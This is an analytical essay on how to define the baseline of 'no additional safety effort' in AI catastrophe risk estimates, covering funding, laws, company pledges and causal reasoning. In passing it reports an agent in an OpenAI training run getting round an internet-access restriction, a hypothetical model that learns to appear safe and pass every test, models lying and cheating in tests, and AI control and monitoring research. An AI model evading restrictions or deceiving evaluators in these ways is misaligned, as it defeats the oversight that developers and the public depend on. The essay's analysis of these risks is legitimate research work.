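Manifund warns that many of these numbers are best guesses and that some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The rows for the OpenAI Foundation and Longview are especially doubtful. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", which also covers biological defence, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. By November it had not published a list of them. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. If the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing and Longview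 gave no more than in 2025, the total for 2026 would still be about $1.46 billion, more than two and a half times the 2025 total.

Coefficient's own figure for 2025 is lower than Manifund's because Manifund adds together two of Coefficient's public funds, one of which pays for work on global catastrophic risks more generally. An estimator who writes "safety funding stays at its 2025 level" should therefore say whose total she is using.

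She also needs to say whether she is freezing commitments or payments, because many of the 2026 commitments run for several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three. If funders make no new commitments after December 2026, both organisations will still be spending money from earlier ones in 2028.

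Holding spending constant in dollars doesn't hold the amount of work constant either. Coefficient is encouraging its grantees to buy more computing power and to pay higher salaries so they can compete for talented people. If salaries rise across the field, the same budget pays for fewer researchers.

Staff and money are also separate limits. Coefficient says staff time is the main thing preventing it from scaling up. In its hiring post *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its staff estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, money that might otherwise go unspent. Freezing the number of grantmakers would therefore also limit spending, even if donors had far more to give.

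The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and most of what governments spend. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million whose backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and charities. In the United States, two government research agencies offer universities awards of about $1.5 million each for work on understanding and controlling AI. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years. None of these figures is a yearly government budget, so anyone who wants to hold public spending fixed in an estimate has to work out the total themselves.

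### Research done by AI systems

A fixed number of researchers used to produce a roughly fixed amount of research. In August 2026, Anthropic published a paper on automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that do alignment research. If these systems are useful, a team can do more research each year without hiring anyone, by running more copies or using better models.

A hypothetical field has 1,000 researchers whose AI tools double everyone's output each year. They do 1,000 researcher-years of work in the first year, 2,000 in the second and 4,000 in the third, or 7,000 in total. Without the tools, they would have done 3,000. Someone who assumes "no growth in the safety field" could mean either total.

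Capability research speeds up too. When the evaluation group METR reported in November on AI research at Anthropic, 80,000 Hours summarised the finding as AI helping to build its successor "twice as fast as a year ago". The same week, thezvi noted in the newsletter *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If AI doubles the pace of capability research but increases safety researchers' output by only half, a safety staff of fixed size does 1.5 times as much work each year, but only three quarters as much for each step forward in capability. If the danger depends on the level of capability rather than the date, that staff is falling behind despite its greater output.

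The major AI companies are counting on automated safety research. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Wiblin described their common plan as using AI to work out how to make AI safe once it becomes dangerous. His guest, Cotra, who now works at METR, was fairly optimistic about using each generation of AI systems to manage the risks of the next. But she thought uncontrollable systems could arrive a year or less after AI automates AI research.

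Cotra also said that things can only go so fast while people still have to manage, approve and review. This would presumably limit safety research as well, since a frozen staff can check only so many results. How much that staff can do therefore depends partly on how far people trust work that only AI has reviewed.

An estimator who freezes headcount must also decide whether safety researchers' tools improve. Improving tools would make the baseline grow, while frozen tools would leave safety researchers in 2028 using the models of December 2026 when everyone else has newer ones. The estimator could instead freeze the amount of research, but would then need a way to measure it. Computing power is one possible measure, since it limits how many AI researchers a team can run, but a better model lets a laboratory get more research out of the same computers.

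### A frozen share of AI spending

Another baseline holds safety spending at a fixed share of the world's AI spending, so the absolute amount rises and falls with the total. If AI spending triples, safety spending triples too. People who say that safety should "keep pace" may have this in mind.

To use this baseline, an estimator needs to know the present share of effort that goes to safety, and companies disclose little that would help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. He counted informing the public and arguing for regulation as well as research, and the phrase could mean 10% or 40%. Wiblin found that no major company had committed to redirecting a specific fraction of its AI labour to safety when the critical period comes.

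A promise stated as a percentage can refer to a fixed amount rather than a continuing share. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date" to aligning superintelligent AI over the following four years. Its computing power has grown enormously since, so keeping that promise exactly would have meant devoting a shrinking share of the total.

*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press article on WFTV, gives Anthropic 5,300 employees, so the staff it is moving to safety work in late 2026 make up more than 2% of the company. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. All the philanthropic safety funding in Manifund's table for 2026 comes to a little over 2% of that.

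It also matters whether the share of spending that goes to safety is held fixed for each company or for the whole industry. If two companies each spend $100 million, and one puts 10% into safety and the other 2%, the industry's share is 6%. If the less careful company then triples its spending and neither changes its share, the industry's share falls to 4%. An estimator who holds each company's share fixed therefore assumes less safety work than one who holds the industry's share fixed.

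### The recent trend

In a *trend baseline*, safety effort keeps growing at its recent rate, which depends on what the estimator measures and over which years.

A curve fitted to the number of technical safety staff since 2010 gives growth of 21% a year. The wider field, including policy and advocacy, grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, when it had 1,100 people. It would have about 2,850 people in 2030 if it grew by 21% a year from 2025, and about 5,900 if it grew by 40%. An earlier extrapolation, made in 2022, gave 484 technical staff for 2025, but the later count was about 620.

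Funding gives an even wider choice of baselines. Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in 2025 and nearly tripled in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund gave between $5 million and $6 million a year until 2024, gave $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. In early 2026, an estimator using only the Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures would have concluded that safety funding was flat.

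Much larger sums may be coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to WFTV. The money is for good causes including global health and animal welfare, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. In the same article, Kumar Garg, who matches funders with scientific projects, warns that turning such wealth into useful grants is hard.

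An estimator who extrapolates a trend that includes 2026 and then adds this windfall would count part of it twice, because some of the growth in 2026 is a response to the expected windfall. Coefficient says it is expanding now partly because it expects new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money well.

The trend in safety funding could also reverse. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen asks how likely it is that leading AI companies will lose about 80% of their value within two years. A commenter on his draft reported that Claude had estimated 10%, and added that his own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn hold much of their wealth in AI. A trend baseline for safety funding therefore includes a forecast of AI share prices. A crash might also slow AI development, however, and each dollar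 of lost funding would then matter less.

### Existing law and company commitments

"Existing regulation" can mean that officials keep enforcing current laws, legislators pass no new ones, and companies keep their current promises. An estimator may also use it to mean only the laws, since companies can change their policies at any time.

Two important sets of rules already apply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can demand information from developers, test their models and fine them. Since January 2026, California's law on frontier models (the most capable ones) has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state.

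Two other laws have been enacted but are not yet fully in effect. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires developers to have safety plans and report incidents, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Someone who assumes existing regulation in an estimate made in December 2026 might include only the European and Californian rules, or all four laws.

The wider reading is more natural. New York's law will apply after December unless someone repeals or blocks it, which would itself be a change in regulation. Under the narrower reading, the estimator therefore assumes such a change while claiming to assume none. But she may have forgotten the laws that had not yet taken effect, in which case neither reading describes what she assumed.

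The dates matter most if a catastrophe comes soon. According to thezvi, Christiano said in November 2026 that there was a material risk of an AI takeover in the next six to twelve months. A takeover in that period would almost certainly come after New York's law takes effect and before Illinois's audits begin, so the audits could reduce the risk only if companies prepared early. If an estimate covers the whole century, the audits would be in place for nearly all of that time.

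Congress could also pass a law that overrides state laws, which is called pre-emption. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei opposes broad pre-emption and wants federal rules to set a minimum. Anyone whose baseline is existing law has to specify whether the state laws would survive action by Congress, even though that baseline assumes Congress does nothing.

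Courts can change what existing law requires without new legislation. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* reports that four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November, claiming that the companies' behaviour is already "blatantly illegal". If the judges agree, present law will have been stricter than most people thought. An estimator can count such a ruling as part of existing law or as a result of the groups' additional effort.

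Some official work has begun but has not yet produced anything a baseline could include. In October the US government's new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting. It commissioned a report on the risks to cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models, and asked one of its members to set up a way to report incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). An estimator who holds government action fixed as of 31 December has to decide whether to assume that the Force will complete these tasks or leave them unfinished.

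Any new federal AI law passed after the November 2026 elections would clearly count as additional effort. Candidates who favoured regulating AI did well, but the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* says it is unclear whether stronger measures have wide support. Proposals include a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI permanently, and five principles for legislation from Amodei. His principles include compulsory tests and a power to stop a company from training or using a model whose capabilities have outrun its safeguards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes both proposals.

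Company commitments are harder to hold fixed than laws because companies rewrite them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge, and under it Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A baseline in which companies keep their current commitments therefore included the pledge in January but not in March. In November, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement accusing Anthropic of watering down its commitments.

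What companies did during 2026 doesn't match what they had promised either. Both of these large developers held back some training in the summer and autumn:

- In August OpenAI said it had stopped part of the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. In September an agent in a training run got round a restriction on internet access, and OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools.
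- Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In November it announced that it was delaying the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks.

Amodei wrote that the November delay was meant to improve the model's security and alignment, and InfoCom reports that he ruled out a security incident as the cause. Anthropic therefore slowed down even though it had withdrawn its promise to do so when safeguards were lacking. An estimator who holds written commitments fixed leaves such delays out, while one who holds conduct fixed has to say whether companies will delay again, because the pause ends in January. OpenAI's pause also seems to have been temporary, since by early December the newsletter writer thezvi was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in *AI #197*.

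Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before using a more powerful model to improve its successors, and Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days. A baseline dated December 2026 includes the 14-day wait only if a plan to try something counts as a commitment. Anthropic already works with outside evaluators who have access inside the company, and OpenAI has agreed to allow some form of this.

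The White House accord has the opposite problem, since its text is finished but nobody can enforce it. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company breaking its voluntary promises is enough to endanger the public. An estimator who "includes the accord" may assume that all six companies comply, that they comply only while doing so requires little sacrifice, or only that the document exists.

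### One group stops

Shah's excluded-group baseline left out longtermists, who were a fairly recognisable group in 2019. By the end of 2026, longtermists, their funding and the AI companies have become hard to separate.

Removing Coefficient Giving would cut the 2025 total in Manifund's table by about 72%, but the expected 2026 total by only about 54%, because other funders are growing faster. The Center for AI Safety writes that Anthropic's leadership is "roughly" the sole funder of the AI safety world. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where Coefficient Giving is the largest funder and draws mainly on Tuna and Moskovitz's money. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but the couple's stake is now in a nonprofit, and most of his fortune began at Facebook. The Anthropic co-founders' pledge could make the claim more accurate in later years.

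Many people with roots in the excluded group now work elsewhere. Cotra has moved from Coefficient to METR, and Christiano, who previously worked in the US government, is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. An estimator who removes a longtermist from an AI company's safety team can leave the post empty or assume that the company hires someone else. The loss may be small if the company would have filled the post anyway, but if the post exists because longtermists argued for it, the estimator has to say whether the company would keep it once they stopped.

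She also has to say whether the group's payments stop when its work does. Redwood's grant from Coefficient runs for two years, so a group that stops in December 2026 would keep paying for research until about the end of 2028 unless it cancels the grants it has promised.

Excluding Anthropic could mean removing the whole company or only its safety work, and the difference matters because it also builds some of the most capable models. The Center for AI Safety argues that Anthropic has done more than any other company to advance recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Removing the whole company would also remove its contribution to the danger, so the risk might even fall. The condition "without further safety work from Anthropic" keeps its models and removes only the people, delays and rules meant to make them safe.

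## Testing whether a baseline can be held fixed

An estimator can choose a baseline and give it a date, yet still describe a world that could not exist. To check, they can ask whether companies would still have a product to sell without the safety work, whether people would keep behaving the same way, who exactly belongs to any group whose efforts are excluded, and whether "fixed" effort means a constant amount or a constant share of total effort.

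### Would the product survive?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual example of safety work that companies may not be able to do without. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which Christiano wrote soon after ChatGPT came out, argued that the method he had helped invent was "not that important to the bottom line". He thought companies could do nearly as well by training a model to imitate good answers, and could fix the obvious faults with cruder methods. A commenter objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. Christiano replied that OpenAI had also improved the underlying model, trained it to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy to access.

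They then argued about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney. Ord recalls that it threatened revenge on a journalist who had written a negative story about it. One outside observer guessed that Microsoft had spent a few months training it with the best available alternative to RLHF, and the commenter called the result "economically unviable". This evidence is weak because it rests on a guess about how Microsoft trained one product. Ord also says that Microsoft suppressed the behaviour and ended up with a real challenge to Google's search engine.

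For a zero baseline, the disagreement matters less than it seems. Christiano's alternatives also teach a model to behave, so both sides assume that a company needs some such method before it can sell a chatbot. Removing only RLHF leaves an industry with somewhat different products, but removing every such method may leave no industry. Cotra similarly thinks that the basic measures in her naive safety effort are enough to stop a model from using prejudiced language or deleting a customer's entire codebase, and that companies have to solve such problems to make a model commercially and politically viable.

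In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety and general ability go together in 26 chat models. They combined each model's scores on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, weighting the tests so that the models differed as much as possible. They then checked whether the models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on various safety tests, each scored so that a higher result means a safer model.

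| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer in conversation | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats people of different ages, genders and races alike | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful conduct in text adventure games | −50% |
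| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer a user wants | −67% |

The capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so the top three safety tests behave much like additional capability tests. If "safety" means a good score on those three, it will improve as models do and can't be held fixed. The bottom two rows show the opposite. More capable models were more sycophantic, so constant effort to reduce sycophancy would probably mean worse behaviour as capability grows. A fixed baseline makes sense there, provided the estimate holds effort fixed and lets behaviour change.

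The models tested date from 2024 or earlier and had already received varying amounts of safety training, so the correlations mix the effects of capability and that training. Benchmarks on everyday ethics or flattery also provide little evidence about whether a model would try to take over.

The best reply to this difficulty is that an estimator need only remove the safety work that customers wouldn't pay for, not everything that makes a model safer. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests identifying such work by checking whether a new method also improves general performance, such as accuracy at recognising images. It gives the example of anomaly detection, or spotting unusual inputs, which researchers can improve without making a model much more capable overall.

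The baseline is harder to hold fixed for research done inside companies. Shah told Wiblin that Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, such as speaking several languages and answering quickly, and that a change made for safety has unexpected effects on the others. He also said that the alignment research he favours, which fixes current problems and tries to anticipate the next few models, looks very similar to capability research. An estimator can still leave out a safety team's work, but she shouldn't assume that the rest of the product would stay the same.

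### Would people stand still?

In a frozen baseline, AI systems usually grow more powerful while the people who work on safety do no more than before. This becomes less plausible over longer periods. Systems that act in the world will sometimes fail in public, and the estimator has to explain why the failures don't lead anyone to hire more staff, pass a law or delay a product. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in 2026, which is evidence against complete inaction.

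An estimator can say which of several possible reasons for inaction she has in mind. The danger may be invisible. In Cotra's story, the model learns to appear safe at all times and passes every safety test, so the company has little to react to. People may also disagree about what an incident means. Ord said in 2024 that credible investigations were about evenly split on whether Covid came from a laboratory. Research that makes pathogens more dangerous was continuing more or less as before. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would also fall on people outside any one company or country, so each has less reason to react than the danger warrants.

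People who treat flat effort as the pessimistic case often overlook that effort can fall while the danger grows. Ord describes how the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding work on nuclear peace and arms reduction after supplying about 45% of the money for it. Experts had to look for other careers when he thought the world needed them more than at any point in three decades.

Shah argued the other side in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He said he would be very surprised if AI caused human extinction by deceiving people and nobody had caught a system deceiving people in some earlier, less harmful case. He also found it hard to believe that countries would race ahead with no thought for safety, even if they expected the winner to gain enormous power, because extinction would be worse than losing. If he is right, a world with plenty of warnings and no additional safety effort is unlikely,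 because researchers would notice the warnings and some would act.

Cotra replies that her condition is a deliberate simplification. She asks what would happen with only basic precautions so that people can see what safety efforts need to accomplish. An engineer does the same when she calculates the load on a bridge without its supporting cables. Nobody plans to remove the cables, but the calculation shows how much they must carry. The reply works if readers treat the number that way, but not if someone presents it as a forecast or compares it with forecasts such as Ord's one in ten.

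Holding methods fixed causes a different problem, because researchers sometimes change their minds about what is safe. Shah told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that two or three years earlier, people had favoured training models on more writing about alignment so that the models could help with alignment research. He said opinion had since moved towards filtering such writing out, because it might teach a model to act like a malicious AI or tell it which safeguards to evade. A baseline that holds the practices of 2023 fixed might therefore include one that many researchers now think is harmful. The estimator can avoid this by holding staff or money fixed and letting researchers decide how to use them.

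### Who belongs to the excluded group?

A baseline that leaves out one group must define who belongs to that group. Otherwise, two readers will remove different people and imagine different worlds. Company staff are especially hard to classify, and Shah told Wiblin that company safety teams are probably the biggest influence on the technical work of making AI systems safe.

Ideas can reach organizations that the people behind them never join. Shah said Redwood Research's work on AI control was probably the most useful outside research for Google DeepMind. His team had always planned to monitor its systems, but it learned from Redwood to distinguish between models that people can trust and models they can't, and how to test whether a monitoring scheme works well. DeepMind would still have those ideas if Redwood closed tomorrow, but if Redwood had never existed, DeepMind might have found them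 later or done without them.

The argument about RLHF shows how hard it can be to tell what would have happened without the safety community. Christiano doubted that nobody else would have developed the method. He gave the example of John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, and said Schulman would have done the same thing or something equally good. The commenter objected that Schulman also had safety motives, so he was a poor example of what people outside the safety community would have done. According to the commenter, the only other capability-focused laboratory that had set up its own RLHF process was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from the same place. To settle the question, they needed an example of an organisation that the safety community hadn't influenced, and neither could offer one.

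The best way to hold the baseline fixed is to define the group by what it stops doing and when it stops. "People who believe in longtermism" is a poor definition, since beliefs are private and few people announce a change of mind. "Organisations on this list make no new grants and hire nobody after 31 December 2026" is much better. Anything they did or taught before that date stays in the world. The estimator still has to decide whether companies fill the posts that group members leave, but she can state her decision in one sentence. The survey that asked about "no further investment or work" by three named communities came close to this, but its main weakness was that it defined the communities by their members' beliefs.

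DeepMind also shows why estimators should be careful about counting a whole team as additional safety effort. Shah said that its AGI safety team existed well before he joined, and that safety was one of the reasons Demis Hassabis founded the company. An estimator who removes the whole team because some of its members are longtermists would also remove safety work that the company itself wanted.

### A level or a share?

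If safety spending starts at 2% of AI spending and stays at a fixed level while AI spending doubles every year, its share falls to 1% after one year and to about 0.002% after ten. Holding the level fixed and holding the share fixed are therefore similar assumptions over a few months but very different ones over a decade.

Which of the two is more useful depends on what kind of problem safety is. Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes 10,000 researcher-years of work, none of which has to be repeated. A thousand researchers will finish in ten years, whatever the rest of the industry spends, so it makes sense to hold the level of safety effort constant. But extra spending by the rest of the industry could bring powerful systems sooner, and if they arrive in five years, half the work will still be left.

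If researchers have to test and correct every new model separately, and the number of models grows with spending, the same thousand people cover a shrinking part of the work. A fixed share then describes "keeping up" better. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* uses roughly this framing when it describes how safety researchers can improve the ratio between safety and capabilities while others advance capabilities. Real safety work probably includes both tasks that must be repeated for each model and tasks that carry over from one model to the next.

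A company's safety work may be limited by how many changes it can make at once, rather than by money or staff. Shah told Wiblin that Google DeepMind could do many things to improve safety, but only a few at a time, because each takes a long time and might upset something else in the model. His team increasingly needed people who could put obvious ideas into practice. In a company like that, doubling the safety budget might do little, and halving it might do less damage than expected. An estimator who holds the budget fixed would then be fixing something that barely affects the risk.

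AI systems that do research will affect some kinds of safety work more than others. Shah expects that once AI can greatly speed up capability research, a company willing to spend the computing power can speed up alignment research in much the same way, although he thinks the two differ more now. A fixed share of computing power might therefore let technical safety research keep pace. He is less hopeful about governance, which needs different skills, and he doubts that people who work on it will want to use AI to work faster. Holding a single share fixed for all of "safety" can therefore hide governance work falling behind even if technical research keeps up.

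Some estimators mean a fixed level of safety effort and know that its share of the total will fall, because the falling share is what worries them. That baseline is fine as long as they state it.

### Learning that effort stayed flat, or forcing it to

Even with a well-defined baseline, the probability of catastrophe if safety effort stays flat can mean two things. It can be the probability if we learn that effort stayed flat, which is called *conditioning* and which causal inference researchers often write as P(catastrophe | flat). It can also be the probability if someone makes effort stay flat, which is called *intervening* and often written as P(catastrophe | do(flat)).

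The answers differ because whether safety effort stays flat isn't random. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know how hard it is to align powerful AI with what people want, and thinks there is a 40% chance that it is hard and a 60% chance that it is easy. With flat effort, the risk of catastrophe is 60% if alignment is hard and 5% if it is easy.

Suppose that a law caps safety effort at today's level in every world. The cap tells her nothing about how hard alignment is, so she keeps her original odds:

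0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.27

Now suppose there is no cap, and people respond to what they see. In the hard worlds, alarming failures keep appearing, and effort stays flat only 20% of the time. In the easy worlds little goes wrong, and it stays flat 70% of the time. If she learns that effort did stay flat, she should suspect that she is in an easy world. Hard worlds with flat effort make up 0.40 × 0.20, or 8%, of her probability, and easy worlds with flat effort make up 0.60 × 0.70, or 42%. Effort therefore stays flat half the time, and when it does, the chance that alignment is hard is 8 out of 50, or 16%. Her risk is now

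0.16 × 0.60 + 0.84 × 0.05 = 0.138

or about 14%. She has not changed her mind about the danger in either kind of world. The flat budget is simply good news about which kind she lives in.

Conditioning can even make safety work look harmful. Suppose more effort lowers the risk to 35% in hard worlds and 3% in easy ones, so it helps in both.

| | Effort stays flat | Effort rises |
|---|---|---|
| Someone forces it | 27% | 16% |
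| Someone learns it | 14% | 23% |

In the bottom row, risk seems to rise with effort, because people mostly work harder in worlds where more effort is needed. Similarly, hospital patients die more often than healthy people who never visited a hospital, because hospitals treat the sickest people. The top row shows the effect of the extra work.

Flat effort can also be bad news. Suppose the forecaster is worried about institutions, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the companies and governments in charge are reckless and a 60% chance that they are careful. If safety effort stays flat, the risk is 60% with reckless institutions, which also rush products out and ignore warnings, and 5% with careful ones. Forcing effort to stay flat gives 27% again. But now it is the reckless institutions that let effort stay flat, 70% of the time, against 20% for the careful ones. Flat effort then occurs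 in 0.28 + 0.12, or 40%, of her probability, and 70% of that belongs to reckless institutions. If she learns that effort stayed flat, she should put the risk at

0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.435

or about 44%. In the first example, learning that effort stayed flat cut the figure from 27% to 14%. Here it raises it from 27% to 44%.

The reversal happens only if recklessness does harm in some way other than by reducing safety spending. If reckless institutions were dangerous only because they spent too little on safety, then forcing everyone to spend the same would make the reckless and the careful equally dangerous, and flat effort would be no further reason to expect catastrophe. Both patterns probably operate. A flat budget in 2030 might mean that alignment had turned out to be easy or that nobody in charge cared, and anyone who conditions an estimate on it has to weigh the two possibilities.

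People who ask about a world without additional safety work usually want to know what removing that work would cause. Bergal's question to Shah, about things going well "without additional intervention by us", is most naturally read this way, as asking what her group's absence would cause. Respondents to the survey about three communities were also told to assume no other important changes, which discourages them from treating the communities' inaction as a sign that the problem has gone away.

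Ord's book doesn't specify whether his one in three risk under business as usual is a conditional probability or the result of an intervention. If it is a conditional probability, his figures limit the chance of business as usual to at most one half, but that limit disappears if it is the result of an intervention. For example, suppose half of all worlds are hard, with a 60% risk under business as usual, and half are easy, with a 7% risk. Suppose also that people carry on as usual in every easy world and in 40% of the hard ones, and that their response cuts the risk to about 4% in the remaining hard worlds. Then the total risk is about one in six, forcing business as usual everywhere gives about one in three, and the chance of business as usual is 70%.

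### The same words in different years

"No additional safety work" means no work beyond what exists when the phrase is used. In 2022 that meant a baseline field of about 400 people, and in September 2025 it meant about 1,100. Unless the writer states a cut-off date, the baseline moves forward every year.

Successive estimates of the risk without additional safety effort can stay the same even when safety work has reduced the risk. Suppose an estimator puts this risk at 20% in 2019 and again in 2026. The 2026 baseline already includes the seven years of safety research done in between. That research may have lowered the estimate by five percentage points while new evidence about the difficulty of the problem raised it by five.

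Ord's climate example, in which people lowered one part of the risk and scientists found another part smaller than feared, shows the two effects separately. Climate scientists use a set of emissions paths, numbered so that a higher number means more warming by 2100. Many of the most alarming predictions assume the highest path. Ord says that the world is now clearly not on it, and is heading for somewhere between the two lowest. He calls this a causal change. (Some climate researchers would object that the highest path was never likely, in which case part of the change is new information.)

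Ord contrasts this with climate sensitivity, which is roughly how much the world warms if the amount of carbon in the atmosphere doubles. Without feedback effects, the warming would be about 1.2°C, but changes in water vapour and clouds add an amount that is hard to estimate. For forty years the likely range was 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with about a one in six chance of a higher value. Much of the existential risk came from that upper end. The latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C and put the chance that sensitivity is below 5°C at 95%. Ord calls this an evidential change.

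The distinction gives a rule for updating a no-additional-effort estimate. If the estimator keeps the original cut-off date, only new evidence should change the figure, not the work her condition leaves out, however successful it was. New evidence includes what everyone outside the excluded group has done since then, because the original figure relied on a guess about how they would behave. If she moves the cut-off date to the present, the work done in between becomes part of the baseline, so both that work and the new evidence should count.

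AI is harder to sort than climate change. Ord counts governments' new interest as good and the race between the largest technology companies as bad, and both are things people did. The other main development on his list is that companies moved from systems trained to win games to language models trained on human writing. He found its effects quite mixed. Language models come with a great deal of information about human values, so the challenge is now to make them care about those values. They were also not inherently agents, so the scenario he had concentrated on in his book did not directly apply. Nobody adopted language models mainly for safety reasons, so for someone estimating the risk in 2019 the move was more like a discovery about which technology would arrive first. Ord expected people to build powerful agents out of language models, and companies have since done so, which has removed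 part of the benefit.

### Re-dating Shah's 10%

In 2019, Shah estimated a 10% risk of catastrophe without further work from longtermists. To show what updating an old estimate involves, this section estimates the risk of the same catastrophe with the cut-off moved from August 2019 to December 2026. Some of the inputs are invented, so the result illustrates the method and should not be quoted as Shah's view.

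The starting point should be his later correction for sudden jumps in capability, which raised the figure to about 15%. He would get that five-point increase by moving about 8% of his probability from worlds where the risk is 10% to worlds with such a jump, where he told AI Impacts the risk is 70%.

The next step is to add later evidence. In December 2025 Shah told Wiblin that AI development had progressed fairly smoothly, and that an unexpectedly capable model seemed pretty unlikely. If that halves the extra 8%, the risk falls to 12.5%. Halving may be generous, because Shah also expects that AI could eventually speed up its own development a great deal. He thinks progress would still be smooth for a given amount of computing power and labour, but fast in calendar time. In November 2026 METR found that AI was helping Anthropic to build its successor much faster than a year before, which makes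 that concern more pressing.

Other evidence has done less to change his mind. Models now lie and cheat in tests, but he told 80,000 Hours that most of the examples he had looked into don't closely resemble a competent system pursuing an ambitious goal of its own. He also gives little weight to the fact that today's models mostly do as people ask, because his original worry was about systems whose reasoning people can't follow, and those don't exist yet.

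The cut-off date changes only at this step. Shah's corrected figures, 15% without longtermists and about 9% with them, imply that longtermist work would remove about two fifths of the risk. If half of this benefit has arrived by December 2026, through research, training and the people longtermists have placed in companies, then one fifth of the risk has already gone, and 12.5% becomes 10%.

| Step | Kind of change | Running figure |
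|---|---|---|
| Shah's answer in August 2019 | None | 10% |
| His later correction for sudden jumps | Evidential | 15% |
| Smooth progress since then halves the chance of a jump (invented) | Evidential | 12.5% |
| Half of the longtermists' expected benefit is already in place (invented) | Causal | 10% |

With these inputs the figure returns to 10%, so someone could truthfully report "10% without further work by longtermists" in both 2019 and 2026. But the 2026 estimate includes Shah's seven years of further work and Redwood's research on control, which the 2019 estimate excludes. If longtermists had achieved three quarters of the expected benefit instead of half, the last step would give about 9%.

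In 2019 Shah relied on ordinary AI researchers to notice faults and correct the underlying cause. Some of the people who now do that work inside companies are longtermists, so an estimator who removes longtermists from December 2026 also removes some of the correction that he credited to everyone else. This probably raises the figure, though by less if the companies replace the longtermists with people who look for the same faults.

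## How the baseline moves the headline number

Shah's 10% assumes one level of safety effort. An all-things-considered headline number, the single figure people quote, averages over several. The sum used earlier for flat and rising effort extends to any number of levels:

P(catastrophe) = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

Here p₁ is the chance that effort ends up at the first level, r₁ is the risk of catastrophe if it does, and so on up to the last level, *n*. The levels must not overlap and must together cover every possibility, so that the chances add up to one.

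Suppose three forecasters each consider three levels of safety effort: much more than now, a continuation of the recent trend, and a freeze at today's amount.

| Forecaster | Risk with much more / trend / frozen effort | Chance of much more / trend / frozen effort | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid | 10% / 20% / 40% | 30% / 50% / 20% | 21% |
| Oscar | 10% / 20% / 40% | 10% / 40% / 50% | 29% |
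| Ruth | 15% / 30% / 60% | 70% / 25% / 5% | 21% |

Ingrid's headline estimate is 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.40, or 21%. Oscar agrees with her about the risk at every level of effort but publishes 29% because he expects people to do less. The gap between their headlines therefore doesn't reflect a disagreement about how dangerous the technology is. Ruth puts the risk at every level 1.5 times as high as Ingrid does, yet she also publishes 21% because she expects people to do more. If it became clear that effort would stay frozen, Ingrid's estimate would rise to 40% and Ruth's to 60%.

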